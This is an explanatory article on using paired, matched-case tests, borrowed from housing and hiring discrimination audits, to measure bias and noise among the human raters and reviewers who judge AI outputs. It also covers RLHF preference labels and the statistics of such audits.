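# Auditing the Human Reviewers of AI Systems with Paired Tests

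## Where do people check AI, and why test the checkers?

Auditing the human reviewers of AI means running experiments on the people who judge AI outputs, to find out how far their judgements can be trusted. These people have one of two jobs. A rater scores or compares outputs, usually so that a developer can train or evaluate a model on the results. A reviewer approves, rejects or changes a system's output while the system is in use ("reviewer" is also the general word for both). In both jobs the human verdict tends to become the standard, so a model counts as good because raters prefer it and a decision counts as safe because a reviewer approved it. But people are inconsistent and biased. One way to detect bias comes from research on discrimination in hiring and housing, where investigators send out matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then compare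 how many replies each version gets.

### From one rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit, and the chatbot writes two responses. Response A is four sentences long. It gives the legal deadline for returning a deposit and tells the tenant to demand the money in writing. Response B is twice as long, opens with sympathy, suggests a friendly phone call and leaves out the deadline. A rater reads both and picks A, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

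Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels from people to change how a model behaves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model, which only continues the text it receives, and train it on sample questions and answers until it replies to requests. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number for a response. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

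No rater takes part in that last step. InstructGPT's developers trained their reward model on raters' comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to score responses to 31,000 prompts. The reward model could have learned any mistakes the raters made.

Developers ask for comparisons because telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a good one. But each label gives little information, because the chosen response need only be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Raters can sometimes indicate how strongly they prefer one response (the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in early work), but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain "A" or "B" before training.

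The bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical treatment of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 0.73, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

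Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is a response's score and σ is the logistic function. Suppose response A currently scores 1 point higher than response B. If the next rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores change a little. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores change about 2.7 times as much. A careless label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a careful label that agrees with them. With enough labels, these opposing changes balance out. If 60% of raters prefer B, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by about 0.4.

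The formula has no term for who the rater was, which response came first on the screen, or why the rater chose as they did. If 60% of raters pick B, the fitted gap for this pair is the same whether they picked it for its advice or because it is longer.

### How much training still depends on raters

Much of the training in 2026 needs no human rater. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the main alternatives. In mathematics and coding, a program can check an answer against a known solution and issue the reward. For open-ended tasks, a language model acting as a rater, called a model judge, can mark each response against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), and the marks combine into a score. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

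Developers still pay for human reviewers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI says only that GPT-5.6 learned partly from information that users, "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

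These disclosures show that people still help train the models, but not how much of a model's behaviour comes from their input, and nobody outside the companies seems to know. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF, with little transparency about the process.

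Revenue and pay give a rough idea of scale. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models. These figures come from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which summarises a financial document obtained by The Information. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

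Not all of that buys preference labels. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya through two Mercor projects. On one, several hundred people invented questions, wrote ideal answers and then drew up detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. On the other, Katya graded users' conversations with a chatbot on whether it had followed instructions and struck the right tone. This grading is rating in the old sense, whereas the written criteria are of a kind that a model judge can later apply thousands of times. A person's idea of a good answer still shapes those judgments, but it enters a stage earlier and has more influence.

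*JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where a program cannot check the answer. The deposit question is one such case. Human preference labels are probably no longer the main source of progress in mathematics and code, but they are still a standard part of supervision for advice, tone, tact and most of what people ask chatbots about.

### People who approve AI output in use

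Suppose a tenants' advice service adopts the chatbot. The model drafts response B, and a staff member reads it and decides whether to send, change or discard it. That person is a reviewer, and the arrangement is common. In hiring, a system ranks the applicants and a recruiter decides whom to interview. In code review, a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's software for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a human reviews. In content moderation, a classifier takes down a post and a moderator decides on appeal whether to restore it.

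A rater's mistake is pooled with thousands of other labels, which may dilute it, and may later affect answers to everybody. A reviewer's mistake immediately affects one applicant or tenant. These jobs also differ in what happens if nobody acts. A patch does nothing until somebody accepts it, while a deleted post stays deleted unless somebody intervenes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list this default among the features that shape human oversight in practice, along with whether people see the machine's suggestion before or after forming a view.

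Wilson and colleagues' larger complaint is that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety that nobody has demonstrated. Some laws now require human oversight, based on what Green, a critic of such policies quoted in their paper, calls "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the job. The paper also cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in creative tasks. The review doesn't show that reviewers are useless, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. But a reviewer's presence alone is no evidence that the decisions are good.

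### What can be wrong with a verdict

In the earlier example of the two responses about the deposit, a rater might pick B, the long sympathetic one without the deadline, for several quite different reasons.

The rater may be inconsistent, picking B on Monday and A on Thursday when shown the same pair. They might be tired, click the wrong answer, or have no opinion but be required to choose.

Or the rater may be biased, meaning that their errors lean in one direction. Perhaps they mistake long answers for careful ones and would have picked B whatever it advised. Such a rater can still be consistent, choosing B on Monday and again on Thursday.

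A third explanation is that the rater misunderstood the instructions. They ask which response is more "helpful", and the rater takes that to mean comforting when the developer meant useful for recovering the money. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same word as their example, with one annotator reading "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and another as actionable. They point out that a consistency check will not catch the problem, since someone who always answers the wrong question gives stable answers. Catching it takes other methods, such as asking raters how they read the instructions.

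Two raters can also disagree without either having made an error. They can understand the question the same way, read both responses carefully and each give the same answer every time. One thinks a tenant should insist on their rights from the first day, while the other thinks it is better to phone the landlord and accept a week's delay to keep a decent relationship. Because they differ in values, it would be a mistake to correct either of them.

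The distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Adding raters reduces the effect of inconsistency. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of eleven raters picks it 92% of the time. But adding raters amplifies a shared bias, which is an error that many raters make in the same direction. If the look of a long answer leads 60% of raters to pick the worse response, a majority of eleven picks it 75% of the time, and a larger group would pick it even more often. Misunderstanding calls for better instructions. A difference of values calls for a decision about whose judgement should count, or for a model that can serve both people.

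How much of human raters' error is noise and how much is bias remains partly open. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF assumes, before any averaging, that people hold a preference and that the task captures it. They concede that many rating tasks probably meet those conditions, especially those with a clear gap in quality between the responses. Lambert's book offers practitioners the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse. That may well hold as a comparison between the two sources, but the book also warns of raters who favour long answers, flattery, or whichever response opens better. Developers need to measure whether human errors are almost all noise. If they were, developers could simply buy more labels, and there would be little reason to test raters for anything except consistency.

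### Why a gold answer cannot expose its own errors

The usual way to measure a rater is to slip in some items with a "gold" answer, a verdict that the developer treats as correct, and count how often the rater agrees. The problem is that for a question like the deposit one, the gold answer also comes from people, typically an expert or the majority of an earlier panel.

If the panel prefers long answers, it may choose B as the gold verdict even though B omits the deadline. A new rater who notices the omission and picks A then scores zero on that item, while a rater who shares the panel's weakness gets full marks. If the developer drops low scorers, the remaining workforce becomes more biased while its measured accuracy rises. The accuracy figure does not reveal this because it measures agreement with the panel, and a rater and the panel can agree because both are right or because both are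 wrong in the same way. Where raters differ over values, a gold answer is worse than unreliable because it marks a legitimate view as an error.

Gold standards can be faulty even in programming, where right and wrong seem firmer. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose tasks human developers had screened, after a check of 138 tasks found real faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A faulty task can cause a correct program to be counted as a failure by the model. Finding these faults required re-examining the tasks, and most human judgements can't be checked against a compiler or known solution.

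A paired test works even when nobody has settled which response gives better advice. Auditors show raters the deposit question once with response A as written and once with A padded to the length of B, keeping the advice the same, and compare how often A wins. If the padded version wins more often, length is swaying the verdicts.

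## How does a paired test reveal bias?

The paired test grew out of efforts to expose housing discrimination in the United States. A Black applicant who is told that a flat is taken cannot tell whether a white applicant would have been told the same. In the 1950s, scholars and community groups began testing this by sending people of different races to ask about the same home. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the method from those early partnerships to four national studies, the last of which ran 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas in 2012. Researchers call this kind of field experiment an audit study. According to *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017), they use it mainly where people would give socially desirable answers in surveys and interviews.

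### From testers to written applications

A housing test starts with an advertised home. The organisers pair a white tester with, for example, a Black tester. They give the testers incomes and household details that qualify each of them for the home. The testers contact the agent separately and ask about the advertised home and similar ones. Each then records what the agent offered, without talking to the other.

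The order of the visits matters because someone else may take the flat in between. In the 1977 national study, the Black tester always went first for rentals and the white tester always went first for sales, which could have biased the rental and sales results in opposite directions. Later national studies randomised the order.

Researchers also sent matched testers to job interviews, where it is harder to keep two people alike. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes three weaknesses of these studies. Managers matched testers on height, dialect, dress and hairstyle and trained them for days, but an employer could still respond to a difference the managers had missed. The testers also knew the study's purpose. In one project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination, so a tester might have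 unintentionally behaved in a way that produced the expected result. And because testers are expensive, most studies could afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair could drive the findings.

A correspondence study avoids these problems by using written applications. The researcher can send the same CV to different employers, choosing at random whether each copy carries a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Researchers had used the method mainly in Britain before Bertrand and Mullainathan used it in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

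The researchers took real CVs from job websites and removed the names. They adapted CVs from Boston for use in Chicago, and the reverse, by replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They then searched Massachusetts birth records for the names most distinctive of each race and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as Black. They sent four CVs in response to most job advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black-sounding name on one of each.

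Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, wanted to know which employers such gaps come from. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. At each company they aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They left a day or two between pairs so that the employer would not notice the test.

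Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. But the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after allowing for sampling error. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost.

Men and women did equally well on average, but the gap between them varied even more from company to company (a standard deviation of 2.7 points). Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed both biases.

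Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a procedure expected to produce about one false accusation among the 23. This took up to a thousand applications per company, which suggests how hard it is to detect bias in one individual.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose an auditor puts 200 pairs of applications before a company's recruiters. Versions A and B of each application differ only in the applicant's name, and the recruiters approve or reject each one. The results might look like this:

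| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A approved** | 68 | 30 |
| **A rejected** | 12 | 90 |

Both versions received the same verdict in 158 pairs, which are called concordant. The other 42 pairs (21% of the total) are discordant, with 30 favouring A and 12 favouring B. The net gap is the share of all pairs that favoured A minus the share that favoured B, which here is 15% − 6% = 9 percentage points.

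Could a gap that size be luck? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no verdicts, answers this from the discordant pairs alone. If the name makes no difference, a discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. In 42 tosses one would expect 21 heads, give or take about 3.2 (the standard deviation, which is half the square root of 42). Thirty heads is 2.8 standard deviations too many. The usual formula expresses the same thing as a square:

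(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

b is the number of pairs that favoured only A, and c is the number that favoured only B. If names made no difference, a value of 7.7 or more would occur about once in 200 such experiments (p ≈ 0.005). An exact binomial test gives a slightly larger p-value of 0.008.

Concordant pairs don't count towards the statistic because they can't show which version the recruiters prefer. The recruiters may have approved or rejected both applications simply because both were strong or both were weak. Suppose the auditor adds 800 hopeless applications in matched pairs and the recruiters reject both versions every time. The statistic stays at 7.7 because the new pairs add no evidence about direction, but the net gap falls from 9 points to 1.8 because the name now changes the decision in a much smaller share of cases. An auditor therefore has to report the gap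 as well as the p-value, and describe the cases that produced it. For the original 200 pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 3 to 15 points, so the test gives good evidence of a bias towards A but only a rough estimate of its size.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive, because much of the variation between applications comes from differences in quality, which the two members of a pair share. The recruiters approved 98 A versions (49%) and 80 B versions (40%). If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the applications as coming from 400 unrelated applicants, the p-value would be about 0.07, which many researchers would call inconclusive.

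Bertrand and Mullainathan's results can be counted in a similar way, treating each advertisement as a pair. Employers treated the two races equally for 1,166 advertisements, almost always by calling nobody. They favoured white names for 111 and Black names for 46. McNemar's formula gives 26.9 for those figures, far more than chance would plausibly produce, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's own test of symmetry led to the same conclusion. Since most employers received four CVs rather than two, this only approximates a true paired test.

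### What random error does to the count

Unbiased recruiters will still produce discordant pairs. For example, they might give both versions of every application the same verdict when careful, but make a mistake on one verdict in ten, at random. A pair becomes discordant when they make a mistake on only one version, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Of 200 pairs, about 36 would be discordant, with around 18 favouring A and 18 favouring B, so the expected net gap is zero.

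Oh and Yinger distinguish two measures of discrimination in housing tests. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. In the 2012 study, agents favoured white renters over Black renters in 28.4% of tests and Black renters over white renters in 19.6%, a net difference of 8.8 percentage points. The gross measure includes chance differences, such as when the white tester visited first and the flat was taken before the other tester arrived. The net measure removes these differences if they favour each group equally often.

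The net measure can also understate discrimination. If some agents in mostly Black neighbourhoods deliberately favour Black renters, subtracting their tests hides discrimination in both directions, just as averaging hid the sex gaps in the companies Kline and colleagues studied. Oh and Yinger therefore treat the net measure as a lower bound on systematic discrimination in favour of white home-seekers.

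Random slips make a real bias look smaller if they are equally likely on either version. If recruiters' careful verdicts would have produced a net gap of 9 points, slipping on one verdict in ten reduces the expected gap to 7.2, because some slips reverse a biased verdict. But recruiters who always read version A first, while they are fresh, may make different mistakes on version B, and the auditor would then record a gap unrelated to the name.

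### When identical applications are not enough

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection to paired tests that applies even when two applications are identical on paper and employers believe the two groups are equally good on average. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can hide real discrimination or find it where none exists. Neumark (2012) explains the reasoning in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

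An employer judges an applicant partly on the CV and partly on qualities it does not show, such as reliability or judgement, and offers an interview if the two together seem to meet some standard. Researchers give both groups equally strong CVs, but they do not control the unseen qualities. Suppose these qualities have the same average in both groups but vary more in group A.

The employer applies the same bar to everyone, but group A has more people whose unseen part is exceptionally good and more whose unseen part is exceptionally bad. If the researchers send out weak CVs, an applicant can clear the bar only with an exceptionally good unseen part, so group A gets more interviews. If they send out strong CVs, an applicant fails only with an exceptionally bad unseen part, so group B gets more interviews.

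With a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the unseen part, the chances of an interview are:

P(A) = Φ((x − c) / σ_A)

P(B) = Φ((x − d − c) / σ_B)

In these formulas, x is the score for the CV and c is the bar. σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the unseen part in each group, and d is any penalty the employer imposes on group B. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

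Let the bar be 70 points, and let the unseen part have a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 5 in group B. The interview rates are then:

| CV score | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 80 | 84% | 98% | 84% |

If the employer imposes no penalty, a study that used only weak CVs would still find a 14-point gap against group B, and one that used only strong CVs would find a 14-point gap in group B's favor. If the employer does take five points off everyone in group B, a study that used only strong CVs would find no gap.

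Variation in the unseen part can affect the result even though an employer who has only a CV cannot observe it. Neumark suggests that employers may guess at the unseen part, and that their guesses may vary as widely as the actual qualities do in each group. In a 2010 working-paper version of the same article, Neumark simulated studies with 2,000 Black and 2,000 white applicants and no racial penalty, but more unseen variation among the white applicants. The usual analysis produced false gaps of up to about ten percentage points, against Black applicants when the CVs were weak and in their favour when the CVs were strong.

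How much this undermines an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a difference in callbacks beyond chance means the names changed employers' decisions about those CVs. Neumark does not count a gap as discrimination if it comes only from unequal variation, because such a gap depends on the quality of CV the researchers happened to choose. Kline and colleagues use a broader standard, under which an employer who lets perceived race influence a decision has treated people unequally, whatever the reason. That standard suits an audit of reviewers better, because the audit tests whether an irrelevant feature changed the verdict. But Heckman and Siegelman's argument is a good reason not to assume that a gap found with weak cases will appear with strong ones.

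The problem is probably smaller for raters of chatbot answers than for recruiters, because a rater can read the whole text they are judging, while a recruiter is trying to predict how a person will behave at work.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark needs applications of different quality to separate a penalty from unequal variation. The more the unseen part varies in a group, the less a better CV raises that group's chances. In the table, raising the CV score from 60 to 80 moves group A from one standard deviation below the bar to one above it, and moves the penalised group B from three below to one above. The 20 points therefore equal two standard deviations in A and four in B, so one standard deviation is 10 points in A and 5 in B. At a CV score of 70, group A is at the bar and group B is one standard deviation below it, so the penalty is 5 points.

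Neumark estimates the penalty with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows unseen variation to differ between groups. The method rests on three assumptions: employers decide by comparing applicants with a threshold, the unseen variation follows a known type of distribution (here the normal), and at least some qualifications count equally for both groups.

The assumption about qualifications is the easiest to doubt. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. They took this to mean that employers reward Black applicants less for better credentials. Neumark suggests instead that employers may value the credentials equally, but that what the CV doesn't show varies more among Black applicants. If employers do discount a Black applicant's honours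 or work experience, Neumark's method would wrongly attribute the effect of that discount to variation.

Researchers can partly check this assumption when CVs differ in several ways. Wider variation should weaken the effect of every qualification in the same proportion, while an employer who discounts only degrees would weaken only the effect of degrees. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data passed the check, though passing does not prove the assumption. In Neumark's simulations where the assumption was false, the method still gave the right answer when there was no discrimination, but it tended to exaggerate the amount when there was some.

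The correction raised the estimated racial gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6 in the 2010 version. If the model is right, the researchers had sent out fairly weak CVs, which favoured the group with more unseen variation and hid some of the discrimination.

Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction more widely in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* More than 80 field experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing had appeared since 2000, but Neumark and Rich found only ten with the variation in applicants' quality that the method requires, six on jobs and four on rented housing. All 13 estimates from the job studies had originally shown discrimination. After the correction, six still did, while the other seven fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

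Some estimates changed substantially. A Belgian study had found that employers were 8 percentage points less likely to call back applicants with Turkish names. The corrected estimate was 4 points in those applicants' favour, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a Malaysian study, apparent discrimination against Malay applicants became discrimination in their favour. In Canada, the correction strengthened the original finding, raising the estimated penalty for Chinese applicants from 5 points to 13.

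However, a loss of statistical significance is weaker evidence against the original finding than a change in the estimate. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the correction raised the estimated penalty only from 7.3 to 7.6 points, but its standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8. The corrected estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether employers treated these applicants fairly, and Neumark and Rich acknowledge that in this case the data gave no reason to reject the simpler model that had found discrimination. They also say that ten studies cannot represent the whole literature. Still, their results are a reason to be less confident about the size of any gap measured with applicants of only one quality.

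The housing estimates all held up, and most barely changed. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord may need to know little beyond whether the tenant can pay, which an enquiry can convey well. An employer has to work with the person, so what the application leaves out matters much more.

### What else a name may signal

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so employers may call Lakisha less often than Emily because they think she comes from a poorer family. To check for this, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to see how educated the mothers of children with each first name were, then compared names within their lists. They found little connection between the mothers' education and the callbacks. A good address also did not help Black-named applicants more than white-named ones, although it might have if employers were mainly worried about class.

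Kline and colleagues used a larger set of names and checked whether callback rates differed between first names of the same race and sex. The differences were no greater than chance could explain (p = 0.24), and the result for surnames was similar. A few names with strong class associations are therefore unlikely to have produced the gap. Employers could still associate distinctively Black names in general with a lower class, since that would affect every Black name in the experiment and create no differences among them.

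A gap in treatment does not show the motive behind it. Oh and Yinger describe three explanations that housing researchers have tested. An agent may dislike minority customers, may fear losing prejudiced white customers, or may use race as a clue to a person's finances or preferences, which economists call statistical discrimination. More than one may apply to the same agent. Researchers try to tell them apart by looking at where the gaps are largest. For example, agents who fear losing white customers should discriminate more when their office is in a white neighbourhood.

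Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries where many jobs involve dealing with people, as one would expect if employers anticipated customers' prejudice. This evidence is indirect, and the same behaviour often fits several motives. For example, a real estate agent who shows Black buyers fewer homes in white neighbourhoods may be trying to please the white residents or assuming that Black buyers would rather live elsewhere.

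## How is a paired test built for the people who check AI?

A rater or reviewer works through a queue of cases that someone else fills. An auditor who can add to that queue can mix matched cases in with the ordinary work and record the verdicts, without sending testers to view flats or posting CVs to employers, as housing and hiring audits do. The hard parts are making two cases that differ only in the intended way and knowing how much a difference in verdicts proves about the reviewer.

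### Choosing a feature that should not matter

Position on the screen is the easiest feature to justify changing, because a response doesn't get better by appearing on the left. The auditor shows a rater the same two responses twice, swapping their sides the second time, and a rater who picks the left one both times has contradicted themself. Changing the user's name is nearly as easy to justify for the question about the deposit, because the legal deadline is the same whether Emily or Lakisha asks.

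An auditor has to justify the feature that differs between the two versions for each kind of task, because a feature such as age can matter in one task and not in another. For example, a chatbot might tell somebody with chest pain to rest and see a doctor next week. A reviewer could reasonably approve that advice for a patient of 20 and reject it for a patient of 70, so different decisions on the two versions would be medically justified. If the same two people asked how to reset a password, their ages would be irrelevant. Dialect needs particular care, because a casual reply may suit a message full of slang better than it suits a formal one, even though the advice is equally good for both.

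The supposed author of a text is a harder case. If a reviewer can check everything in the text, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program wrote it. But a reviewer with two minutes and no way to look up citations might sensibly trust a text less if told it came from a program known to invent citations. The auditor can avoid most of this difficulty by giving reviewers the means to check, or by asking only about things they can see on the page.

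Style raises a similar problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of chatbot responses that differ in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It tests vagueness on scientific questions, where preferring the vague answer would be a clear flaw. A vague answer tells the reader less, so a rater is right to mark it down. The benchmark for such a pair is therefore a gap in favour of the specific answer, and a gap of zero would mean that the raters had not noticed the difference.

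Settling all this in advance is safest. A few people who know the subject can judge whether the right verdict is the same for both versions of each pair, and the auditor can drop the pairs on which they say no or disagree with each other. If they do this only after seeing the results, it is too easy to explain away an embarrassing gap as legitimate.

### Swapping a label

The simplest pairs keep the text and change a label, but even that takes some care. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, but their method would work equally well on people. They began with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns throughout. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large,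 mixed Texas universities, since a women's college or a historically Black one could contradict the new name. For the same reason, they blanked out mentions of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, and of where the applicant had worked while at college.

They then checked that the swap had registered by asking the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. An auditor of human reviewers should put that question to a separate group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with passers-by in Chicago, because asking the reviewers themselves would reveal the test.

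A name can suggest more than the trait the auditor wants to vary. Besides class, it can suggest a migration background, according to research summarised in PoliSciData's *Names Signal More Than Race*. Using many names for each group, as Kline and colleagues did, is a partial check on this problem.

A name swap can also change less than the auditor wants. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the models could still infer race and sex accurately from the rest of the application. A reviewer who ignores names but marks people down for a phrase common in one group would pass a name-swap test, because a gap of zero shows only that the reviewer didn't react to the name.

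Reviewers should also see every part of the case at once. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* discusses emails to legislators, who see the sender's name before deciding whether to open the message but see everything else only after opening it. This uneven exposure biases the comparison between the name and the other details. Many review queues have the same flaw because reviewers choose their next case from a list that shows users' names. Assigning cases one at a time, with everything on one screen, removes this flaw.

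### Rewriting, and rewriting back

Swapping a label can't make an answer longer or more flattering, so someone has to rewrite the answer. A language model can do this cheaply, but it rarely changes only what it was told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *RATE* with a deliberately trivial feature, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They had GPT-4o rewrite a review that began with a vowel, and was full of typing errors, to begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. They then had it rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and scored all three versions with a reward model.

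| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The reward model scored the original two points below the rewrite because the original had spelling errors. Someone who compared only those two versions could wrongly attribute the difference to the opening vowel. The second and third versions are both free of errors, and they get the same score, which correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect.

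The RATE procedure (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) does this for a whole collection of texts. For a text y that already has the feature, it computes

effect = S(Re(Re(y, without), with)) − S(Re(y, without))

where Re(y, without) is the text rewritten to remove the feature, Re(…, with) puts the feature back, and S is the score. For a text that starts without the feature, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. The average over all the texts estimates how much the feature matters. The original drops out of the comparison, so both halves of each pair have been through the rewriter. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

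The researchers tested the method on a case where they knew the true effect. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, and raised the share of misspelled words in steps. An opening vowel should make almost no difference to the score, however bad the spelling. As the errors increased, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

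The proof that the errors cancel rests on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter is equally likely to make an unintended change, such as correcting spelling, whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The second is that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. GPT-4o corrects spelling almost every time, so the first assumption is reasonable for typing errors. It is much less reasonable for length. A model tends to add details when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten one, so rewriting twice won't cancel these unintended changes.

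Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to make 100 pairs for each of their five features, and three people judged each pair. One of their published examples shows why length is hard to test. In the short version, regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is supposed to add only words, but it also includes a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. A rater who chose it might be rewarding padding or might want to know how long to exercise. Reber and colleagues accept that only a reader's judgement can finally decide whether a rewrite is good enough. An auditor with a few hundred pairs can and should read every one.

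### One person or two

The auditor must next decide whether the same person judges both versions. If so, that person's general strictness cancels out because it affects both verdicts equally. If two people split each pair, differences in their standards also affect the comparison. Suppose the two verdicts differ on 20% of pairs when one rater judges both versions, and on 40% when two raters split them. Estimating a true gap of 10 points with a standard error of 3 points then takes about 210 pairs with one rater and about 430 with two.

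Someone who sees both halves of a pair may recognise it, and then copy their first verdict or guess what the auditor is looking for and behave well. Either would hide a bias. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, found signs of this among mortgage lenders. They sent each of 118 lenders four emails about a week apart, two of them from same-sex couples, who seldom contact a lender. Over all four emails, lenders were 11 percentage points less likely to answer a same-sex couple. The gap was 27 points in the first two weeks, excluding any second email from a same-sex couple. The sample was small, and the researchers inferred the lenders' suspicion from the change in their replies rather than asking them. But Weichselbaumer, who studied discrimination against lesbian job applicants in Germany, compared paired with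 single applications and also concluded that pairs can bias the result by being conspicuous.

Raters see hundreds of similar texts a week, which makes any one text easier to forget. The auditor can make a pair harder to notice by leaving days or weeks between its two halves, filling the gap with ordinary work, and choosing routine cases, such as a question about a deposit, over memorable ones.

Another solution is to cross the versions over. With 80 cases, one rater sees cases 1 to 40 in version A and cases 41 to 80 in version B, while a second rater sees the reverse. Neither sees the same case twice, and across the two raters, differences in strictness and in case difficulty cancel. This works well for finding out whether a workforce is biased, but it is weaker for judging one person, who sees different cases in each version. If that person approves about half of the cases, the standard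 error of the gap between their approval rates for A and B is around 11 points, compared with 7 for someone who judges both versions in 40 pairs.

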